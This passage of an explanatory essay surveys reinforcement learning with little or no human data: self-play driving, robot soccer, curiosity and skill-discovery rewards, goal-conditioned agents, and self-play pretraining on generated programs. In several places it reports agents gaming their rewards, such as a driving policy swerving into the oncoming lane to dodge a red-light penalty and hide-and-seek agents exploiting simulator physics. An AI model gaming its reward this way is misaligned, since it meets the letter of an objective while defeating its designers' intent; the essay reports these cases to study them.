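| Limit jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | None |

The Tartu version also pays a tiny amount for moving forward. Under these formulas, a cautious agent with a collision weight of 1 that hits a car at 10 m/s loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints. A reckless agent with a weight of 0.1 loses 0.2, less than one waypoint is worth. (Sisask and colleagues left out the stop-sign penalty partly because their map doesn't separate stop signs from yield signs. They also find GIGAFLOW's paper inconsistent about whether it had one.)

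People therefore wrote much of the traffic code into the reward, but not how to merge. In one test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a highway. After 100 million steps of experience, summed over all agents, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 100 billion, all of them got through. Agents also learned to turn around in several moves, and to circle the block when traffic made a three-point turn impractical. Rewarding agents for reaching a destination without crashing makes them likely to find some solution to these problems, but it doesn't specify which one.

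### Benchmarks without human driving data

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of their recorded data. On each benchmark, it beat the previous best system, which was a specialist in that benchmark. On Waymax, which uses recordings of real traffic, it scored 99.16% on a combined measure that the team devised, as Sisask and colleagues note. The human drivers in the recordings score at most 99.07%. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged that it could have avoided only five.

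The CARLA result required less generalization than the others, because GIGAFLOW trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. nuPlan and Waymax use real streets that were absent from its training, so those results are better evidence that a policy can learn to drive without human examples.

The most quoted figure is an average of 17.5 years, or over 3 million km, of simulated driving between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two numbers aren't comparable. The simulated drivers shared the road with copies of themselves, all set to put safety first, and the policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of having to find them in camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to simulated images.

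### Yielding without a right of way

The Tartu drivers scored only 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW's. The 29 is for the one of two network designs that did better on most safety measures. That network was a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had 57 simulated years of experience instead of 9,500, so the gap is weak evidence about self-play itself. Sisask and colleagues' findings about how the network drove are more useful.

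Researchers set up 63 encounters in which two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, although the reward had no term for yielding. But in 59% of the encounters, the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one case. The policy had learned that one vehicle must yield, but it had not learned the human right-of-way rule.

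It treated pedestrians in much the same way. It gave way to 85% of those already crossing, usually by passing behind them, but stopped for only 39% of those waiting at the kerb.

Learning by self-play is limited because copies of one network can settle on any convention that avoids crashes, and their experience doesn't show them which one people use. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as a main obstacle to putting self-play drivers on real roads. A small amount of human data can help in some conditions. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests among rule-following simulated cars. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut that to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps with no human driving gave 5.8%. More varied roads can evidently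 improve safety more than demonstrations do, though a low crash rate doesn't show that a driver follows human conventions.

### When the simulator is wrong

An error in a simulator, unlike the weakness in KataGo's play, can immediately bring reward to an agent that stumbles on it. Besides box surfing, Baker and colleagues saw hiders flee the arena behind boxes and agents exploit inaccuracies in the physics. The hiders' last strategy, locking every box, defended against box surfing, which couldn't happen in the real world.

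In the Tartu simulator, the line that marks a red light crosses only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers reviewed. Their early agents also took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the researchers added a limit on tyre friction.

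Apple's team put a lot of work into fixing simulator bugs, which caused a growing share of the remaining crashes as the policy's own mistakes became rare. The researchers repeatedly trained a policy, watched videos of its failures, and fixed the bugs they found. The simulator had recorded some vehicles as leaving the road because of gaps in the map less than a millimetre wide. This work is human input, even though it supplies no examples of good driving. AlphaZero's designers had no equivalent task because the rules of chess can be programmed exactly.

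### Soccer on a physical robot

Moving a policy onto a real robot is a good check on this problem, since a trick that depends on faulty physics should fail there. The robotics company Skild AI reported such a transfer in *Physical Self-Play* in September 2026. The company says it gave its model, S1, the single objective of scoring goals and had it play against recent versions of itself in simulation. After 140 simulated years, Skild AI transferred the policy to a humanoid robot, which played a match. The company says dribbling past defenders, shielding the ball and tackling emerged because they helped the model score.

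S1's earlier training, however, used human videos, gloves, simulation and teleoperation, in which people control robots remotely. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that before self-play the model also practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human reference to follow. Shielding and tackling are therefore better examples than dribbling of skills that nobody specified, if the company's account is right.

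Skild AI argues that pretraining on human data limits a robot to human ability and that self-play could help it far exceed that level. Its post includes videos but no scores or win rates, and the company has not yet published its detailed training and transfer methods. Google DeepMind had already transferred soccer skills from simulation to miniature humanoid robots in research published in 2024, so the transfer itself is not new. The newer claim is that self-play can improve a general robot model already trained extensively on human data, and testing it would require comparing the model before and after self-play.

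## Agents trained without a task reward

Every agent described so far trained on a reward that people defined for its task, such as +1 for a win or a penalty for hitting another car. Researchers have tried several ways to do without this task reward. An agent can earn reward for finding things it predicts badly, or for behaving in ways that a classifier can tell apart. It can also train to reach a given state.

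### Prediction error as curiosity

A curious agent has a second network that predicts what it will see next. After seeing $x_t$ and taking action $a_t$, the agent earns

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

where $\phi$ turns a screen image into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and $f$ is the network's prediction of that list. The predictor trains on the agent's own experience, so its error falls wherever the agent has spent a lot of time. To keep earning, the agent has to go somewhere else.

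In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with a curious agent on each side, two simulated physics tasks and two 3D mazes. In the main experiments, they used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

The researchers also hid from the agents when a game ended, because that signal can act as a reward. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that earns +1 for every step it survives will get a high score. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the start. The curious agents learned to avoid this anyway, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

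The choice of features made a large difference. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. With features learned by working out which action had led from one screen to the next, curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. With features from a network with frozen random weights, they did so in 70%. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents did about as well as agents trained on the score. The best Mario agent, which trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once, reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

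### Games built to reward novelty

Burda and colleagues themselves raise an objection to these results. Game designers want players to keep seeing new things as they progress, so an agent that looks for novelty will tend to score points. In Breakout, each brick the ball destroys leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. The agent knocks out bricks to see new patterns and collects the points as a by-product. If this is right, the designers have in effect specified the agent's reward through the design of the game.

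The objection seems right about scores, in that a high score from a curious agent is partly evidence about the game. Seeking novelty does not raise the score in every game. In ordinary Pong, the curious agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, so it was learning to keep the ball in play rather than to win. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it scored worse than random play.

It explains less about the skills themselves. Returning a ball hundreds of times requires control of the paddle, with or without points. When curious agents played both sides of Pong, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. A simulated four-legged robot also learned something like walking, in an environment with no levels or secret rooms. That evidence is weaker, because the researchers judged the walking from video and had no good measure of it.

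Some of what the agents learned also carried over to new levels. An agent trained on the first Mario level explored the second faster than one starting from scratch. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agent with learned features benefited from earlier training.

### The noisy television

Using prediction error as a reward has a more basic flaw, which is that some things stay unpredictable however long an agent watches them. Suppose a pixel on a television turns black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. A room that the agent has explored soon gives it almost no reward, but the television keeps giving it 0.25 per pixel.

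Burda and colleagues created this situation in a maze of nine rooms with a reward of +1 at the far end. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, but agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to find it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though some runs eventually reached the goal consistently.

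An agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck in the same way even when nothing is truly random. A predictor that is too small, or that can't see everything relevant, also leaves errors that don't shrink.

In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the improvement in an agent's predictions instead of their error. In its simplest form, this reward is

$$r = L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}},$$

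where $L$ is the prediction error on the same experience before and after the network trains on it. The television now pays 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A new room might pay 0.15 as the error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and then nothing once the agent knows the room. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, suggests that curiosity can in this way organise learning into a curriculum that nobody designed.

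Learning progress is hard to measure because errors fluctuate for many reasons besides learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses learning progress as a reward, but still describes robust exploration around noisy distractions as an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses changes in the network's weights instead of its errors, but says that what counts as progress "is not settled".

Rewarding learning progress has a drawback that rewarding prediction error doesn't. If a pattern is too hard for the network to learn, its predictions don't improve, so the agent gets no more reward for studying the pattern than for studying noise. An agent trained this way would probably treat the parity rule in Nim as noise.

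### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

A curious agent learns a single policy. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, set out to learn many behaviours at once, without a reward for any of them. At the start of each attempt, their program picks a number $z$ at random from a fixed set and gives it to the policy along with what the agent observes. The policy's behaviour for one value of $z$ is a skill. A second network, the discriminator, looks at the agent's state $s$ and estimates the probability $q(z\mid s)$ that each skill produced it. The agent earns

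$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z),$$

where $p(z)$ is the chance of picking that skill in the first place. With 20 skills, $p(z)$ is 0.05. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.05) \approx 2.89$. If it can only guess, the reward is zero. The two networks help each other, because the agent gains by being recognisable and the discriminator trains to recognise it.

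This reward approximates part of a larger objective,

$$\underbrace{\mathcal H[Z] - \mathcal H[Z\mid S]}_{I(S;Z)} + \mathcal H[A\mid S,Z].$$

$\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first two terms are the mutual information between states and skills, which is how much seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the skill. The last term rewards each skill for acting more randomly. If two skills stay close together, random actions will sometimes take one into states the other visits, and the discriminator will misidentify the skill. This term therefore pushes the skills apart.

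A simulated two-legged runner trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards at several speeds, to do flips, and to fall over. A four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, but none of its skills made it walk in a straight line. At least one of the learned skills solved the task in some standard control environments.

However, someone still has to find that skill. The usual way is to score every skill with the task reward and keep the best, so the task reward is still needed after the skills are trained. Starting from the best skill sped up later training on a task, but Eysenbach and colleagues did not count the training needed to discover the skills in that comparison.

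Most distinct skills are useless because the reward depends only on whether the discriminator can tell them apart. With 20 skills, the reward cannot exceed $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, and it reaches that maximum once the discriminator is certain which skill is running. The ant's state has 111 numbers, so twenty skills that each held one leg at a slightly different angle could earn nearly the full reward without the ant going anywhere. The random-action term discourages this but doesn't rule it out. *SCALAR* (2026) describes saturation of the reward as a common problem, and *COLLIE* (2026) notes that maximising mutual information does not encourage exploration and may produce static behaviours.

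Later methods reward skills for reaching states that are far apart, which encourages the agent to travel. But this requires a definition of distance. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) lists several in use, including the time it takes to get between states, how hard a change is to control, and differences in language descriptions. Measuring distance by time requires few assumptions about what people find useful, while measuring it by language brings in a lot of human knowledge.

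Other methods add guidance more directly. Eysenbach and colleagues improved their ant's performance on a navigation task by showing the discriminator only the ant's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the ant went. The counting reward in hide-and-seek also required a choice about which features mattered. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) provides examples by training first on reference motions. Diversity without any guidance does produce real skills, but researchers have found it a poor guide to which ones are worth having.

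### One goal and no reward

An agent can also train on a goal, which is a description of the state it should reach. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of a finished task, such as a block lying in the correct bin. They gave it no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on.

Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, gets its error signal from the agent's own attempts. The program picks a moment from an earlier attempt, with state $s$ and action $a$, and a state $s_f$ that came later in the same attempt. It mixes $s_f$ with states from elsewhere in the agent's experience and trains the critic to pick it out. One network turns the state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$, another turns each candidate into a vector $\psi(s_j)$, and gradient descent reduces

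$$-\log\frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_f)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_j)}}.$$

The critic's training is self-supervised. Suppose there are four candidates, and the correct one scores 2 while the others score 0. The critic then gives the correct one a probability of $e^2/(e^2+3) \approx 0.71$, and the loss is about 0.34. The full version adds a small term that keeps the scores from drifting.

After training, the score $\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$ estimates how much more likely the agent is to reach state $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ than it is in general. The policy learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal. The agent can still learn from a failed attempt how to reach the states it passed through.

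The researchers expected this to fail. Before the agent has reached the goal, the critic has no sound basis for scoring it, and nothing in the method obviously encourages exploration. They tried it on four tasks that random actions essentially never solve. In 600,000 random attempts at each robot task and 400,000 at the maze, they saw no successes. The trained agents needed far fewer attempts to succeed for the first time:

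| Task | Average attempts before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Get through a spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 15,895 |

Well before it succeeded, the arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over. The solution varied between runs. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it into the other bin. In another, it lifted the block and gently dropped it.

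More human help made the results worse. When Liu and colleagues trained the same algorithm on goals that people had chosen to range from easy to hard, it succeeded considerably less often on all four tasks. A standard algorithm with a detailed hand-written reward rarely reached the goal, though that comparison changes the algorithm as well as the reward.

### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has since explained much of it. The paper shows that, under an assumption about how well the critic has trained, the policy acts as if it were earning a reward of $\psi(s)\cdot\psi(g)$ in each state $s$. This reward measures the similarity between the critic's representations of the state and the goal $g$.

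At the start of training, the critic barely distinguishes between states, so it rates them all as similar to the goal. When the agent visits some states without finding the goal, the critic learns to distinguish those states from one another and so rates them as less similar to the goal. The agent then moves on to states that the critic still rates as similar. Once the agent reaches the goal, the critic learns to rate the states along the successful path as similar to the goal, and the agent follows that path again.

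The effect doesn't depend on a neural network. Bastankhah and colleagues reproduced it with a simple table of vectors in a four-room maze and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They attribute the effect to compressing many states into vectors with few dimensions. They prove that visited states lose their similarity to the goal, but the proof assumes that the goal's vector stays fixed, which is realistic only when the agent is far from the goal. The training objective produces something like a curiosity reward without a separate formula for novelty.

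### What depth adds

Networks for this kind of control usually have two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with between 4 and 1,024. They used ten simulated tasks with robot arms, four-legged ants and humanoids, and measured how many of 1,000 time steps the agent spent near its goal. These are seven of the ten:

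| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, push (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, bin picking (hard) | 38 | 219 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U5 maze | 1 | 61 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The largest relative gains come from tasks where the shallow network scored close to zero. In the humanoid's big maze, the score rose by a factor of about 1,000, but the deeper agent still spent less than 6% of its time near the goal. The gain on open ground is more impressive because the deeper agent spent 649 of 1,000 steps near the goal, which is good performance regardless of the shallow network's score.

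Performance often jumped at a particular depth, and the agent's behaviour changed too. The four-layer humanoid agent fell or threw itself towards the target, while the 16-layer agent walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, where a wall blocks the direct route, the 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed, while the 256-layer agent learned to vault the wall, and also to sit on it and worm its way across. Nobody had demonstrated or rewarded vaulting. These results all come from simulation, however, and the previous section gave reasons to be careful about acrobatics in simulated physics.

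Another experiment comes closer to the strict test of going beyond the training examples. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated ant only on goals within three units of its starting point, then tested it on goals up to six units away, around a wall. The 4-layer agent reached only the nearest of these goals. The 64-layer agent sometimes reached the farthest, so it had to some degree combined short trips into a longer one it had never practised.

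Depth helped partly because deeper agents collected better data. The researchers trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, gathered by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow and explored poorly. On fixed datasets that the agent hadn't gathered itself, depth gave little benefit, and in two of three environments it sharply reduced performance. Deeper networks also took longer to train. In the U-shaped maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

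Contrastive training still struggles with long tasks. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the loss, which pushes apart the vectors of similar states and so damages the representation the agent needs for planning. The paper instead uses a critic that predicts when the agent will reach the goal. Agents trained with it matched deep contrastive agents on manipulation and did two to eight times better on long-distance movement.

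The objective in the first version of that idea covered only how quickly the agent reached the target, so the humanoid lunged at it and fell over. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues had to change the objective so that the agent also had to stay there.

### Whether a goal is a reward in disguise

Mathematically, specifying a goal is close to specifying a reward. Liu and colleagues point out that when an environment has a finite set of separate states, their objective is the same as giving a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. People also decide more than the goal. In Wang and colleagues' setup, they choose the range of goals for training and can decide which parts of a state count towards reaching one.

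But the objection is much weaker if it means that people have specified the behaviour. The person chooses only the goal, a single observation of a peg in a hole, which contains no information about gripping or lifting. Hand-written rewards and easier goals that did hint at these steps led to worse results.

That choice matters. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, it seemed to head towards the goal, got stuck, and left much of the maze unexplored. A curious agent needs no goal, but whether it learns anything people value depends on what is novel in its surroundings. Liu and colleagues leave open how to get the same exploration when nobody provides a goal.

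## Pretraining on programs that the models write themselves

The agents in the previous section had no task reward, but they learned from mazes, games and simulated bodies that people had built. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* doesn't use those either. One network writes short computer programs, and a second network trains to predict what the programs print. Neither trains on text, pictures or recordings, yet the second network gets steadily better at predicting all three.

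According to an old argument, this shouldn't be possible because a deterministic program only transforms its input, so a closed loop of computation can't end with more information than it started with.

### The information objection

Two mathematical theories support the argument. Claude Shannon's measures the information in a random quantity $X$ by its entropy $H(X)$, the average number of bits it takes to record the value. A deterministic function $f$ can turn two inputs into the same output, but it can't turn one input into two different outputs, so

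$$H(f(X)) \le H(X).$$

If a program starts from a random seed of 128 bits and prints a million bits, its output has at most 128 bits of entropy.

The other theory deals with single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, and it obeys

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. One way to print $f(x)$ is to print $x$ and then run $f$ on it, so the result never needs a description much longer than those of $x$ and $f$ together.

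*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) applies Kolmogorov's measure to AlphaZero. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short. A short program containing the rules, the algorithm and the random seed could therefore reproduce all of the trained network's tens of millions of weights. By this measure, AlphaZero learned almost nothing from its millions of games.

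Finzi and colleagues accept both inequalities but object that both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing time, for whom knowing the rules of chess amounts to knowing how to play perfectly. They propose a measure for observers with limited computing time.

### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Suppose an observer has time $T$ to spend on some data $X$. The observer can describe the data in two parts, first a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data, and then the data itself, in a code that gives likelier values shorter descriptions. Of all the programs that run within the time limit, let $P^*$ be the one that minimises the total length,

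$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The length of the program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, is the epiplexity. It measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second part, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, is the time-bounded entropy, and it measures what still looks random. Here is an invented example, with a million bits of data and only three programs that run in time:

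| Program | Bits for the program | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin flip | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Medium-sized model | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 |
| Large model | 300,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |

The medium-sized model gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. The large model predicts better, but describing it takes more extra bits than its better predictions save.

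Suppose a cryptographic random-number generator produced the million bits from the 128-bit seed. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed by trying every possibility, but an observer with a realistic amount of time can't tell the bits from coin flips. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for the time-limited observer, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. Their proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Under that assumption, the computation adds apparent randomness but almost no structure to learn.

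Conway's Game of Life shows how computation can also add structure. It is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Some patterns stay still, some blink, and others, called gliders, travel across the grid. An observer with enough time can predict a distant future state by applying the rule repeatedly, which takes a very short program. An observer without that time has to recognise the patterns in the starting position, know how fast each one moves, and know what happens when two collide. A program that contains this knowledge is much longer than the rule, so the epiplexity is higher for this observer. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, and they expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can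 destroy these patterns.

They do have experiments on simpler systems, in which they trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the loss fell quickly and levelled off. Under rule 30, which produces chaos, the loss barely fell. Under rule 54, which produces something in between, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was highest. The three rules are equally short, so the length of the generating program didn't determine how much there was to learn.

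Another test supports the idea that the structure depends on the observer's limits. Finzi and colleagues let some models write out intermediate states under rule 54 before giving the final one. Below a certain compute budget, this didn't help, and models that predicted the final state directly learned more structure as their budgets grew. Above that budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, probably because they had found the short brute-force solution, and the estimated epiplexity dropped.

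Predicting a program's output can even require a method that the program doesn't contain. In another experiment, a program drew a random table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols, used it to generate a sequence, and showed the model only part of the table. The program could look up every probability, but the model had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the lowest achievable by estimating them this way.

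The same reasoning explains AlphaZero's weights. A player with unlimited time would need only a short program that follows every line of play to the end, but a player with limited time needs shortcuts, such as knowing which positions tend to win. AlphaZero's training used an enormous amount of computation to derive such shortcuts from the rules and store them in the weights. A person given only the rules could not work them out in any practical amount of time.

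I would put less weight on the theory than on the experiments.

Finzi and colleagues prove that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of its length. This lower bound grows very slowly, so the case for rich structure depends on measurements, which are estimates. The simplest method takes the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss, on the reasoning that a model with a lot to learn takes a long time to reach its final loss.

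High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on Lichess games with the final board placed either before or after the moves. Putting the board first makes prediction harder because the model has to infer moves that could have led to it. This order also gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. Similarly, a model could learn a huge catalogue of gliders that is useful only in the Game of Life.

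### A generator, a machine and a learner

Most programs print something trivial or random, so few are useful for training on computation alone. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* trains a network to find the useful ones.

The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts their output. Both are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They have the same design and start with random weights. In each round, the generator writes a batch of programs and a simulated machine runs them. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The learner takes one step of gradient descent to get better at predicting the next byte, and the generator takes one step of reinforcement learning. To prevent forgetting, each batch also includes programs from earlier rounds and slightly altered copies of programs that earned a reward.

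The machine runs a variant of Brainfuck, a programming language with eight instructions. Its memory is a row of cells, each holding one byte. The instructions `<` and `>` move to a neighbouring cell, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, `[` and `]` repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is zero, `.` prints the cell, and `,` fills it with a random byte. With unlimited time and memory, this language could express any computation. The machine is also designed to run any string of instructions. It ignores unmatched brackets, wraps cell values from 255 back to 0, and stops after a fixed number of steps, so even an untrained generator that outputs random instructions produces working programs.

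One of the simplest useful programs is `+[.++]`. All cells start at zero.

| Instruction | Effect | Cell afterwards | Printed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | Add one | 1 | |
| `[` | Enter the loop, since the cell isn't zero | 1 | |
| `.` | Print the cell | 1 | 1 |
| `++` | Add two | 3 | 1 |
| `]` | Go back, since the cell isn't zero | 3 | 1 |
| `.` | Print the cell | 3 | 1, 3 |
| `++` | Add two | 5 | 1, 3 |

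The program goes on to print 5, 7 and so on up to 255, then returns to 1. The cell is always odd, so it never reaches zero, and the loop runs until the machine stops it. The learner sees only the printed numbers. Its loss is 8 bits per number if it guesses at random, and falls almost to zero once it has learned that the numbers go up in steps of two. Other programs count in steps of three or five, so the learner does better by working out the step from each sequence than by memorising one sequence.

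### Why difficulty fails as a reward

The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for programs whose output the learner predicts badly, but this would reward noise. A program can print random bytes indefinitely, and the learner's loss on them stays at 8 bits per byte however long it trains, so the generator would get the maximum reward. This is the noisy television problem again, except that here the generator can create the source of noise itself.

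They chose a reward that compares each program with what the learner has recently managed to learn. Let $\theta_{\text{now}}$ be the learner's current weights and $\theta_{\text{past}}$ its weights halfway back through training. If a program prints $y$, and $L(y)$ is the learner's loss on it, the generator earns

$$r = \left|\,\nabla L(y)\cdot P\,(\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\,\right|.$$

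The gradient $\nabla L(y)$ points in the direction in weight space that raises the loss on this output fastest, and $P$ rescales the gradient for each weight as the learner's training algorithm does. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ points roughly along the gradients from the learner's recent training. The reward is large when training on a new program would push the weights strongly in the direction they have already been moving.

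As an invented example, suppose the learner has only two weights, $P$ changes nothing, and $\theta_{\text{past}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ is $(-4, 1)$. A sequence that the learner has mastered has a tiny gradient, such as $(0.01, 0)$, and gets a reward of 0.04. Random bytes might have a large gradient, such as $(0.5, 2)$, but their reward is $|-2+2| = 0$ because the gradient is at right angles to the learner's path. A new counting program with a gradient of $(-1, 0.3)$ gets a reward of 4.3.

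The team settled on this formula after trying several at small scale. It published a comparison using models with one million weights, scored by their loss on natural data in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| What the generator earns | Web text | Melodies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen reward | 5.34 | 2.20 | 5.96 |
| The same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 | 3.26 | 7.14 |
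| Agreement with the latest training step only | 6.39 | 3.35 | 7.22 |
| The measured fall in the learner's loss | 7.40 | 4.14 | 7.59 |
| No generator, programs typed at random | 7.75 | 7.09 | 7.83 |

The fourth row is close to Schmidhuber's learning-progress reward, and it did badly here. But some runs in the third and fourth rows went wrong and ended with very high losses, so those comparisons are rough.

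In the shuffled row, each program gets a reward that another program earned, so the generator learns nothing about which programs are useful. The shuffled system still kept about three-quarters of the improvement over random typing on text and melodies, and about a third on images, so something besides the reward must be helping. One candidate is how the system chooses programs to alter. It sorts them by length and by how deeply their loops are nested, then picks evenly across the groups, which favours complicated programs that random typing rarely produces. People designed that sorting, and the published comparison doesn't test its effect separately.

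### The Fibonacci program

The generator wrote programs that print several well-known mathematical sequences. By round 512 it had produced `,[[.C>.C>]`, which prints Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The instruction `C` is one of ten shortcuts that the researchers added to the original eight instructions. `C` adds the current cell's value to each of the next two cells and empties the current cell.

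Suppose the random byte read by `,` is 1. The program prints 1, and `C` puts 1 in the second and third cells. It moves right, prints 1 again, and `C` adds 1 to the third and fourth cells, which now hold 2 and 1. It moves right and the loop starts again, printing 2 and then 3, and after that 5. (One of the two opening brackets has no partner, so the machine ignores it.)

For comparison, the researchers generated 164 million programs by typing at random, with the same ten shortcuts available. They found 1,526 that counted in equal steps, but none that printed Fibonacci numbers or the geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences that self-play had also found by round 512. They estimate that random typing, at 1,024 new programs per round, would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find any one of these.

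The gap is large, though the comparison seems to favor self-play a little because its figures appear to be the earliest sightings across all of the main training runs. Counting in equal steps appeared in round 0, before the generator had learned anything, while random typing would need about 105 rounds on average to produce it. The researchers also haven't tested whether these sequences make the learner better at natural data.

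They did test whether the generator's output improves as a whole. They collected programs from generators at different stages of training and trained a new small model on each collection. Collections that included programs from later generators had higher epiplexity, and models trained on them predicted text, audio and images better.

### Zero-shot results on text, images, audio and DNA

The main tests are zero-shot. The learner reads natural data as a string of bytes and tries to predict each next one, without any training on that kind of data. The researchers trained models of several sizes, averaged the predictions of models trained from different starting weights, and found the lowest loss for each amount of computation $C$. The results fit a power law,

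$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $E$ is the level at which the loss would eventually stop falling and $\alpha$ sets how quickly it gets there. On web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times the computation removed about a quarter of the loss above $E$.

| Data | $\alpha$ from self-play | $\alpha$ published for training on such data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
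| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

$\alpha$ describes how fast the loss approaches $E$, and $E$ is higher for a model that has never seen the data, so a higher $\alpha$ doesn't mean that self-play beats training on real data. The exponents are also imprecise. The same photographs gave an $\alpha$ of 0.145 with their colour values in one order and 0.066 in another, although the researchers report that the order made no appreciable difference to the predictions.

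The DNA figure needs the most careful interpretation. The file uses eight symbols because each of the four bases appears in upper and lower case, and the case mostly marks whether a stretch is repetitive. A predictor that guessed evenly among the eight symbols would score 3 bits per symbol. One that also used the fact that upper and lower case come in long runs, but still guessed evenly among the four bases, would score a little over 2. The one-million-weight models scored 2.29, which they could have reached by identifying the symbols in use and copying the current case, without any knowledge of genetics.

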